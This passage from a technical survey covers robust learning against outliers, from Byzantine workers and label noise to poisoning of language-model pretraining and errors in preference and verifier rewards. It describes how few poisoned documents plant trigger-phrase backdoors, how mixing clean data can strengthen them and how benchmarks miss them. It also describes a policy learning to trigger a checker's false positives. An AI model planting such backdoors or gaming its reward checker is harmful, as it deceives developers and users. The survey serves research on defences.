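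Reacting helps the adversary more when the algorithm uses the current parameters to decide which examples to trust. Suppose gradient descent starts at 0 and ignores every example more than 4 away from the current w, and 40 of the 100 examples are outliers. If the outliers must all stay at one value, they do the most harm at +4, where they move w to 1.6. An adversary who keeps them 4 above the current w pushes it to 2.67. Bose and colleagues have worked out their bounds only for estimating means and for linear classifiers.

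### Poisoned data and hacked machines

Byzantine workers can react at every step and send vectors that no training example could produce. Data poisoning, a weaker attack, corrupts some machines' data before training, but those machines then follow the algorithm. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found that the error floor has the same order for both attacks. For smooth losses that satisfy the PL condition, with f of n machines bad, that order is fG²/(nμ), where G² now bounds how much the honest machines' gradients differ at any w. A coordinate-wise trimmed mean with momentum achieves this order even against Byzantine workers. No algorithm that relies on the machines' gradients can guarantee a lower order even against data poisoning, because false data alone can make a bad machine look like an unusual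 honest one.

If an attacker can change only the labels, robust aggregation may do more harm than good. Peng, Li and colleagues point out that a wrong label can change the gradient only by a limited amount in common classifiers (*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, 2024). If the honest machines hold very different data, a robust rule may discard useful gradients to remove errors no larger than the differences between honest machines. Ignoring constants, the bound on the squared clean gradient is 25 times as large for a trimmed mean as for plain averaging when 40% of machines are poisoned.

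Peng and colleagues tested this with ten machines, one of which had wrong labels. Plain averaging gave the highest accuracy when each class of pictures was on a different machine, even if the poisoned machine kept switching its labels to whichever class was least likely under the current model. When all the machines had similar data, plain averaging did worse than the robust rules at training a linear classifier on handwritten digits.

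### Algorithmic stability

Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that each machine draws a fresh example at every step. In practice, machines usually train repeatedly on a fixed dataset, so the model may fit those examples better than new ones. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, show that Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned data in this setting.

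They use a measure called uniform stability, which limits how much the expected loss on any test example can change when one of the honest machines' training examples is replaced and the model is retrained. The average difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data cannot exceed this limit, so a smaller limit is better.

Without bad machines, the limit is inversely proportional to the total number of examples. Bad machines add a term, which Boudou and colleagues calculate for convex losses and a server that averages the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves. Under data poisoning, this term is of order f/(n − f). Under Byzantine workers, it is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) if at least a third of the machines are bad. The same factor, which grows with the number of steps, multiplies both terms.

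| Bad machines out of 100 | Data poisoning | Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 (not a proven minimum) |
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

These figures leave out constants. With ten bad machines, the only theoretical result is an upper bound of about the size shown for Byzantine workers. In simulations with 15 machines, a Byzantine attack caused a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data than the worst data poisoning did, for every number of bad machines from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether the difference is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the machines are bad.

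Even data poisoning can make training very sensitive to one example. Suppose three machines have ten examples each, one machine is poisoned, and the server averages the two closest gradients. If the gradients are 0, 0.99 and −1 at every step, the server averages 0 and 0.99, and w keeps falling. If replacing one example on the first machine changes that machine's gradient to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and w keeps rising. But a change in which gradients the server selects can replace at most f of the n − f gradients in the average, and the loss function limits the length of each one. Together, these limits give the order f/(n − f).

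The loss function doesn't limit what Byzantine workers send. If 40 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the honest gradients are as spread out as possible, the Byzantine workers can send vectors twice as long as any honest gradient and still have them included in the average. They can also watch for the effect of the one replaced example and behave differently for the rest of the run once they detect it.

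Neither power changes the order of the error floor, because that analysis depends only on how far the server's vector can be from the honest average, and poisoned data can already push that distance to the bound. A stability analysis instead compares two whole runs on nearly identical data. Gradients computed from fixed data change smoothly as the parameters change, which helps keep the two runs close, but a hacked machine can respond to a tiny difference with a completely different vector.

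Boudou and colleagues prove that the difference in stability can lead to worse performance on new data. In their example, each machine holds one data point, and the gap between performance on training data and on new data is the difference in loss between the two runs divided by 4(n − f). The gap is therefore much smaller than a reader might infer from the table, but the ratio between the two kinds of attack stays the same.

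One proposal is to use zero-knowledge proofs to take away the extra powers of Byzantine workers. With such a proof, a worker can show that its updates come from a dataset it committed to before training, without revealing the data. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because the committed data might be poisoned.

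## Do trained neural networks behave as the two models predict?

Most of the theorems so far concern linear models, or losses with no poor local minima. A large neural network can fit every training label, right or wrong, and few theorems cover how people train one in practice. Experiments can still show whether the kind of outlier matters if they hold the outlier fraction fixed. Talak and colleagues tested only random outliers, but others have compared random errors with organised ones.

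### The same number of errors, arranged differently

Shen and Sanghavi made this comparison on about 3,000 images from MNIST with a small two-layer network. With 30% of labels wrong, ordinary training reached 91.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images when the errors were random, but only 80.7% when all the wrong labels within a class were the same. With 10% of labels wrong, both kinds of error did about equally little harm. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger network, accuracy was almost the same for both kinds even with 30% of labels wrong.

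Results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, help explain the discrepancy. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports tests of many losses on this dataset with a 34-layer network. The table shows accuracy at the end of training for cross-entropy and two losses designed to tolerate noise. About 40% of labels are wrong in every column but the first.

| Loss | No errors | Random | Depends on the picture | Human mistakes | Depends on the class |
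|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.9% | 39.7% | 40.9% | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 61.7% | 57.4% | 57.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% |
| Active negative loss | 70.3% | 61.6% | 60.9% | 56.4% | 45.7% |

In the third column of figures, software generated the wrong labels based on each picture's features. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes these errors as closer to realistic annotation mistakes than errors that depend only on the class. In the last column, every wrong label is the next class in a group of five similar classes.

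With cross-entropy, the three artificial kinds of error do nearly the same damage. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It finds that when an idealised network has memorised every training label, its accuracy is roughly the share of those labels that are correct, whatever the wrong ones look like. If we also allow for the mistakes the network makes after clean training, the predicted accuracy is 60% of 70.9%, or about 43%.

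The kind of label error matters once the training method resists memorising. Generalised cross-entropy scores 18 points higher than cross-entropy when the errors are random, but no higher when they depend on the class. With random errors, 60% of the pictures in a class have the correct label and only 0.4% have any particular wrong one. With class-dependent errors, 60% have the correct label and 40% share the same wrong one, so the correct label is much harder to identify. Human errors fall between these two cases.

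Published error rates can hide this difference. On CIFAR-10, the usual class-dependent errors affect only five of the ten classes (*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, 2025), so a nominal rate of 40% means that 20% of all labels are wrong. Cross-entropy reaches 73.9% accuracy with class-dependent errors at this nominal rate and 58.1% with 40% random errors, which makes class-dependent errors look milder. The fair comparison is with 20% random errors, where cross-entropy reaches 75.2%. At that matched rate, the loss proposed in *Joint Asymmetric Loss* reaches 90.0% with random errors and 79.5% with class-dependent ones.

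### Why early stopping resists random errors

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit CIFAR-10 pictures with completely random labels. The same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Shen and Sanghavi's trimming relies on this order, which they observed on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, whether the errors were random or systematic.

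A linear approximation explains the order. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that the weights of a very wide network can stay close to their starting values throughout training, so its predictions change almost as a linear model's would. Let rₜ be the list of differences between predictions and labels after t steps. For squared loss and full gradient descent,

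rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK)rₜ,

where I is the identity matrix and each entry of K measures how much a step on one example moves the prediction on another. If a pattern in the labels is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the unlearned part of it shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. Patterns with large eigenvalues are the ones that many similar examples share, and the network learns them first.

Suppose 100 pictures of cats are labeled +1 for "cat" or −1 for "dog", and 30 of them, chosen at random, have the wrong label. Let K be 1 between a picture and itself and 0.5 between any two different pictures. K's eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 for the average label, 0.4, and only 0.5 for the deviations of individual labels from that average. The network therefore learns the deviations about a hundred times more slowly than the average.

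Training time here is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and all predictions start at 0. By time 0.1, the network has learned 99% of the average and 5% of the deviations. It predicts 0.33 for the mislabelled pictures, so it still classifies them correctly. These predictions turn negative only after time 0.67. From then on the network is memorising the wrong labels, and its predictions for new pictures get worse too. If a new cat closely resembles a mislabelled one (an entry of 0.95 in K), the prediction for it is 0.34 at time 0.1 but −0.86 at the end of training.

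Now suppose the 30 wrong labels all belong to black cats, which resemble one another more than they resemble the rest (0.9 instead of 0.5). The difference between black cats and other cats is now a shared pattern with an eigenvalue of about 8. Predictions for black cats turn negative at time 0.028, about 24 times sooner than in the random case. At time 0.1, which was a good time to stop in the random case, the network predicts about −0.4 for every black cat, including new ones. Without knowing the correct labels, no one could tell these errors from a real rule about black animals.

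In 2019, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved a version of the early-stopping argument for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the inputs form well-separated clusters and that only a small share of the labels in each cluster is wrong. If black cats form their own cluster, the example violates the second assumption. Once most labels in a cluster are wrong in the same way, their average points to the wrong class, so no stopping time helps.

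Most labels on a particular picture can be wrong even when most labels in its class are right. If careful annotators would call a blurred picture a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time, and 30% of "cat" labels then become "dog", the chance of "cat" falls to 42%. Feng and colleagues show that correcting for the noise could help most on ambiguous pictures like this.

Adjusting the loss for label errors can fail to improve a network's final accuracy. In one set of experiments, the training procedure used the exact probability of every type of label error to adjust the loss. With unlimited data, this adjusted loss leads to the best classifier for clean data. In the experiments, however, accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of training with no adjustment.

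The reason is easy to see for one picture. With ten classes and 40% random errors, let u be the predicted probability that the label on the picture is correct. The adjusted loss is

−log(0.6u + 0.044(1 − u)),

which is lowest at u = 1. A network that can fit each picture separately will therefore still memorise the label, right or wrong. Feng and colleagues did better by limiting what the network could memorise. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a network that had already learned from unlabelled pictures, and they blended training pictures together. At a random noise level of 80% on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 85.6%. The consistency of the adjusted loss is a correct theorem about a distributional outlier model, but it says little about a network with room to memorise a finite dataset.

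### A mark on 250 pictures

An attacker who chooses the examples needs far fewer of them. Shen and Sanghavi added a small mark to 250 CIFAR-10 pictures from one class, 0.5% of the training set, and labeled them as another class. The trained network classified about 90% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but it put 96% to 98% of marked test pictures in the attacker's class.

Random errors at the same rate would hardly be noticeable, since even 10% random errors lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network by less than six points. The two kinds of harm are different, however, because random errors slightly lower accuracy on all pictures, while the marked pictures change the network's behavior only when the mark is present.

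When Shen and Sanghavi trimmed the 2% of examples with the highest losses, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.3%. This worked only because they did the first rounds of selection early in training, when the marked pictures still had high losses. Without early stopping, the defence performed poorly.

### Poisoned documents in language models

Language models learn from hundreds of billions of words, much of it from public websites that anybody can edit. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the earlier practice of describing an attacker's power as a share of this data. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,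 which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Behaviour planted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
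| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attack needed. Performance on prompts without the trigger stayed close to normal. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but they did not test whether their attacks would survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant.

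In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then ran three further stages of training on clean data. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the planted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts. With one type of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

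The result depended heavily on the trigger. With another type of trigger, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it was 1.4%. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to produce a simple behaviour in a raw model, but not a more complicated one that must survive later training.

Larger models also don't always retain more of the poisoning's effect after fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a general preference for one named thing over another, with no secret trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this raised the smallest model's preference by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 (about 40%) remained after fine-tuning. Models ten to twenty times larger kept less than 15% of the effect. One possible reason for the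 contrast with Hu and colleagues is that ordinary fine-tuning examples can correct a preference that shows up in ordinary conversation, but can't directly correct a response to a trigger they never contain.

### Small average error, complete failure on rare inputs

These attacks are consistent with the theorems in which a small outlier fraction does little harm, because the theorems bound an average. Suppose a planted behaviour raises the loss from 0 to 1 on every input with the trigger, and a share p of clean inputs contains it. The average clean loss then rises by p. A theorem that limits the excess loss to ε therefore allows complete failure on a share ε of all inputs. The weaker guarantee of order √ε allows failure on a much larger share, which at 0.00016% poisoning, ignoring constants, is about one input in 800.

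If the trigger never occurs in clean data, p is zero and the planted behaviour has no effect on the clean loss, so a model that has it may still be at an optimum of that loss. Standard tests can miss the behaviour for the same reason. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

Guarantees about the distance to the clean optimum require the clean loss to be curved in every direction. They look stronger because, in a linear model, a small parameter change can only slightly change the prediction on any input of limited size. But a parameter that matters only when the trigger is present doesn't affect the clean loss, so the loss is flat in that direction and the guarantee doesn't apply.

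In the example of the three houses with swimming pools, adding houses without pools would not correct the estimate of what a pool is worth. Likewise, 250 poisoned documents may be 0.00016% of the training text but nearly all of the text that contains the trigger. Within that group, the outlier fraction is far above one half, and adding clean documents without the trigger doesn't lower it. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but not why the number needed is closer to 250 than to 100. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

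In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analyze a regression in which each example carries information about only one parameter. A threshold τ limits each example's influence. If each parameter has only a few examples, one poisoned example can shift its estimate by about τ. Roughly a share ε of the estimates shifts this much, so the average squared error is of order ετ². If each parameter has many examples, the poisoned examples are spread across all the parameters and shift every estimate by about ετ, so the average squared error is of order (ετ)². With ε = 0.001 and τ = 10, these errors are 0.1 and 0.0001. In the first case, nearly all the error from poisoning falls on about one parameter in a thousand.

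Halder and colleagues also trained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. In a smooth problem with a single well-defined optimum, the excess loss should grow as ε². In the toy problem with outliers at +10, for example, it is 50ε². In the language models, the excess loss grew roughly as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because the loss is nearly flat in some directions, but they rely on unproved assumptions to extend their solvable model to language models.

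### When more clean data makes things worse

Adding clean data to a fixed set of outliers can strengthen the behaviour they plant, even though it lowers ε and so improves every bound on the average. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples designed to make it answer in German whenever the user gave a certain name. The model never did so when trained on these examples alone. After they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German to 72% of test prompts with that name and to none of the prompts without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training does not explain the result.

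When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and vanished when all of it was poisoned. In one run, however, a different model did learn the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples alone. Clean data also strengthened the attack in a small network trained on MNIST, where adding 9,000 clean pictures to 500 poisoned ones raised the rate of the attacker's intended error on marked test pictures from 9.8% to 60.5%.

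The proposed explanation is a regression with two inputs, one for the task and one for the trigger. Both are present in every poisoned example, so those examples can't determine which input should produce the behaviour. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, then favours the larger input. If the task's input is five times as large as the trigger's, a light penalty attributes 96% of the behaviour to the task and 4% to the trigger. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so including them shifts almost all of the attribution to the trigger.

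An outlier's effect on a rare input therefore depends on the clean data around it as well as on ε. A company that tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then cause the problem by mixing that dataset with clean data.

### How much poisoning SGD can tolerate

For average loss, plain SGD can be surprisingly robust. Wang and colleagues study a convex loss F, with every allowed w at most D from the origin. The average squared length of the clean gradients is at most G², and poisoning changes the gradient at step t by a vector ζₜ of length at most B. With a suitable step size, the average w̄ of the parameters over T steps satisfies

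E[F(w̄)] − F⋆ ≤ 5D(G + B)/√T + (2D/T) Σ‖ζₜ‖.

The first term is the error from using a limited number of examples, increased by B. The second is the average damage from poisoning. If D, G and B are all 1 and T is a million, the first term is 0.01. Poisoning 1,000 of the million gradients adds at most 0.002, and poisoning 250 adds at most 0.0005. Poisoning 1% of the gradients adds up to 0.02 at any T, which is an error floor. So SGD needs no special defence if the total change to the gradients grows no faster than √T. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a lower order.

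A constant number of poisoned documents in a growing dataset easily meets this condition. If the theorem applied to language models, 250 poisoned documents would have almost no effect on average clean loss. This is compatible with the finding that they can plant a behaviour.

The theorem does not apply to language models, because their losses are not convex. It also requires the limit B, which rules out arbitrarily large outliers under squared loss. The attacker may see the whole dataset but not the random choices SGD makes. For neural networks, Wang and colleagues prove robustness only for two-layer networks in which SGD trains just the first layer. They assume that the clean classes are separable by a margin in the network's initial features and that label errors are random flips.

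The guarantees also require the network to be neither too narrow nor too wide. In experiments on real datasets with poisoned training data, accuracy on clean test data rose and then fell as the network got wider.

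## What changes when the errors are in human or automatic feedback?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on feedback about its answers. The feedback comes from people who compare pairs of answers or from a program that checks whether an answer is right, and both make mistakes. An outlier here is a comparison with the preference reversed or an incorrect reward.

### Training on comparisons

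Suppose an annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, a and b. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the annotator prefers a with probability

p = S(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. The 20% of annotators who choose the lower-reward response are honest too, so their choices are ordinary noise rather than outliers.

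Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. It first fits a reward model by minimising the average of

−log S(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

It then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers with high rewards without straying far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises the same loss with β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) in place of r(x, a), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and its starting version give to the answer, and β is a constant that the user chooses. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that under linear assumptions both methods reduce to logistic regression, so one theorem about wrong labels can cover both.

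### Random flips and how to undo them

Now suppose that a fault reverses each comparison with probability ρ, whatever the answers are. In the data, a then beats b with probability

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ.

Randomly flipping each preference label with probability ρ multiplies the preference rate's distance from ½ by 1 − 2ρ, so the better answer still wins more often as long as ρ is below ½. With 10% flips, an 80% preference appears as 74%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. A 99% preference appears as 89.2%, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. The flips keep the order of the answers but shrink the reward gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones, which matters when a model has to trade one preference against another.

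Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a loss that removes this effect. Let L be the loss for the recorded order of the two answers and L′ the loss for the reverse order. We want weights A and B for which AL + BL′ equals the clean loss on average. The correct order must count once and the wrong order must cancel, so

(1 − ρ)A + ρB = 1 and ρA + (1 − ρ)B = 0.

Solving for A and B gives the corrected loss

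((1 − ρ)L − ρL′) / (1 − 2ρ).

At 10% flips this is 1.125L − 0.125L′, and if the preference in the data is 74%, its minimum is at 80%. An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, instead uses (1 − ρ)L + ρL′, which moves the fitted preference the other way, from 74% to 69.2%, as if another 10% of the labels had been flipped at random.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, each flipped with 40% probability. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. DPO on clean data also reached 0.99.

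The correction has a weakness in flexible models. If z is the fitted reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, then L′ − L = z, and the corrected loss equals

L − ρz/(1 − 2ρ).

This falls without limit as z grows, so a network that can fit every comparison separately will memorise wrong labels, as happened with the corrected losses for image classifiers. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theorems by limiting the size of the parameters.

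### The same flips on one topic

Suppose 10,000 comparisons cover ten topics equally, and people favour the better answer 80% of the time on each. If a fault flips 1,000 comparisons at random, the preference on every topic falls to about 74%, and the corrected loss recovers the original 80%.

If the same 1,000 flips make up all the comparisons on one topic, the observed preference is 20% on that topic and 80% elsewhere. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the model learns the reverse of what people want on that topic. The corrected loss makes this worse by fitting a preference of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 12.5% on the affected topic and 87.5% on the others.

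An attacker who can choose individual comparisons needs even fewer flips. On each topic, 800 comparisons favour the better answer, and flipping 301 of them leaves 499, just under half. A thousand flips can therefore reverse the majority preference on three topics.

Random flips bias the gradient in a predictable way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies policies that score answers with a linear function of known features. If v is the winner's features minus the loser's, reversing a comparison changes its gradient by βv, regardless of the current parameters. Random flips therefore bias the average gradient by ρβ times the average v. The corrected loss estimates this bias from the data and subtracts it. This correction is wrong if an attacker instead flips comparisons whose v points in a different direction from the dataset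 average.

### Guarantees and data coverage

Under random flips at a known rate, the corrected loss is consistent. With d parameters and n comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error by the order of

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ρ),

if the answers in the data vary enough in every direction of the feature space. Reaching a given accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons as with clean data, which is 1.6 times at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%. When the comparisons cover some directions poorly, their bound on the lost reward shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Zhou and colleagues improved this to n^(−1/2).

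Zhou and colleagues also analyse the corrected loss when an adversary reads the dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of the labels. The algorithm is consistent under random flips, but against this adversary its error bound gains a term that more data can't remove. This term is of order √ε in general, and of order ε/ξ if the data cover every direction, where ξ measures how well they cover the least-covered direction.

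If each of the ten topics has its own parameter, each direction gets a tenth of the data, so ξ = 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the ratio ε/ξ is 1, which is too large to rule out a reversed preference. The other term, √ε, limits the root mean square error over the data. An error of 1 on a tenth of the comparisons has a root mean square of √0.1, so both terms allow an error of 1 on one topic. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, when learning from recorded numerical rewards, a gap proportional to ε/ξ is unavoidable even with infinite data.

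In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can change the answers as well as the labels. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, but it is strong contamination, because their attacker sees the data before corrupting it. Their method filters out extreme feature vectors, then fits the reward model with trimming similar to Shen and Sanghavi's.

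| Source | What may be wrong | Directions that the data must cover | Lost reward, at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Labels, flipped at random | All | √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels, chosen by an adversary | Those that matter to the policies compared | √ε + √(d/n) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels, chosen by an adversary | All | ε/ξ + 1/(ξ√n) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Answers and labels, chosen by an adversary | All | Slightly above ε/ξ |
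| Mandal and colleagues | Answers and labels, chosen by an adversary | Those that a good policy uses | ε^(1/4) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Answers and labels, chosen by an adversary | Those that a good policy uses, with a further condition on its average features | √ε |

The table leaves out several constants, and the bounds of Mandal and colleagues assume that n is large. One omitted constant, in the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap, because near-certain comparisons give little information about the size of the gap. For a largest gap of 5, the constant is about 150.

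Coverage matters because the trained policy may produce answers that are rare in the data, where the reward estimate is poor. RLHF can guard against this by judging each policy by the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. A policy that relies on rare answers then scores poorly, so the data need to cover only the answers of one good policy. DPO has no such safeguard, and the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove for it requires the data to cover the answers of every policy in the class.

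### When random and adversarial errors meet

Some datasets contain both random and adversarial errors. To protect annotators' privacy, a company may flip each label with a known probability ρ, so that no single record reveals what a person chose. An adversary may corrupt the labels either before or after this step. Zhou and colleagues show that the same algorithm handles both cases, but their bound on the damage from corruption is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large when the corruption comes after the flipping.

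Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a, the company flips 40% of the labels, and the adversary can lower a's share by one percentage point. If the adversary acts before the flips, a's share falls from 80% to 79%. The flips turn this into 55.8%, and the correction restores 79%. If the adversary acts after the flips, a's share falls from 56% to 55%, which the correction turns into 75%. The correction multiplies every deviation by five, but the flips have already divided any earlier corruption by five.

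Zhou and colleagues believe this extra factor is unavoidable when the data cover every direction. Without full coverage, they suspect a better analysis could reduce it to its square root.

### Removing or reversing suspicious comparisons

Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K, a defence against an attacker who can flip up to K comparisons. It deletes the K comparisons with the longest v, because flipping those would do the most harm, and does not try to guess which ones are wrong. At every step, the parameters stay within Δ/μ of those of ordinary DPO on clean data, where Δ bounds the gradient bias and μ is the curvature. This is the same floor as b/μ in the opening section.

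The theorem doesn't show that trimming helps. Suppose every flip would change its comparison's gradient by a vector of the same length s, and the attacker may flip a tenth of the data. Without any defence, the gradient bias is at most 0.1s. The explicit bound for Trim-K is larger, at 0.31s, because it also accounts for the clean comparisons that the method deletes. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on the comparisons with the longest v.

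A more ambitious defence would find the flipped comparisons and reverse them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a single label is weak evidence of whether it was flipped. Suppose 80% of honest annotators prefer answer a, and a given label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even someone who knew the 80% figure would be wrong 20% of the time about whether the label was flipped. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires reward gaps between the two answers of about log n or more. With 10,000 comparisons, honest annotators would have to choose the better answer 99.99% of the time.

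Luo and colleagues nevertheless prove that their method finds the correct direction of the reward parameters when a fixed share of the comparisons is flipped, even if the flips depend on the answers. Their proof requires the first fit to point roughly in the right direction and the reward gaps to grow faster than log n. Unflipped labels therefore become almost exact as the dataset grows, and the error floor disappears, as in the earlier theorems about exact inliers. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes that the true preference is certain, so every disagreement between annotators counts as a flip.

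### Random errors in an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the annotators with a program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests on a piece of code. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then gives each answer the weight

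(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

and makes answers with positive weights more likely.

Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the average reward is 1 − FNR for correct answers and FPR for wrong ones. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

When both rates equal ρ, this is 1 − 2ρ, the same factor as for flipped preferences.

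Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes over time in a simplified model of GRPO:

dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/s(p),

where s(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, however slowly. If J is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the policy doesn't improve. In experiments on writing Python code with a 3-billion-parameter model, training changed from learning to unlearning at J = 0, as predicted.

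Slower learning still lowers the final score when the training budget is fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the final score in these experiments was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The equation suggests why false positives lower the score more. If 85% of answers are wrong and J = 0.3, s(p) is about 0.21 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 when all are false positives, so learning is about half as fast with false positives.

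Other experiments fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate (J = 0.4). Random rewards, for which J = 0, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark by 21.4 points. One suggested reason is that this model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases. Of the 46 reviewed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the evidence that training tolerates random errors comes largely from one model family.

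### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers also make systematic errors, which depend on what the answer looks like. A checker might reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", or accept anything that opens with a confident phrase. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random errors occur at a constant rate during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

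Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and also any answer that contains a certain phrase. On one prompt, 20% of the policy's answers are correct, 0.8% are wrong but contain the phrase, and the rest are wrong and don't contain it. The checker accepts 1% of the wrong answers, so J is 0.99. Training then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor until the rejected ones have disappeared. About 96% of answers are now correct and 4% are wrong. Every remaining wrong answer contains the phrase, so the false positive rate has risen from 1% to 100%, J is 0, and learning stops. On a harder prompt, where only 0.2% of answers start out correct and 0.8% are again wrong but contain the phrase, the same process ends with 80% wrong answers.

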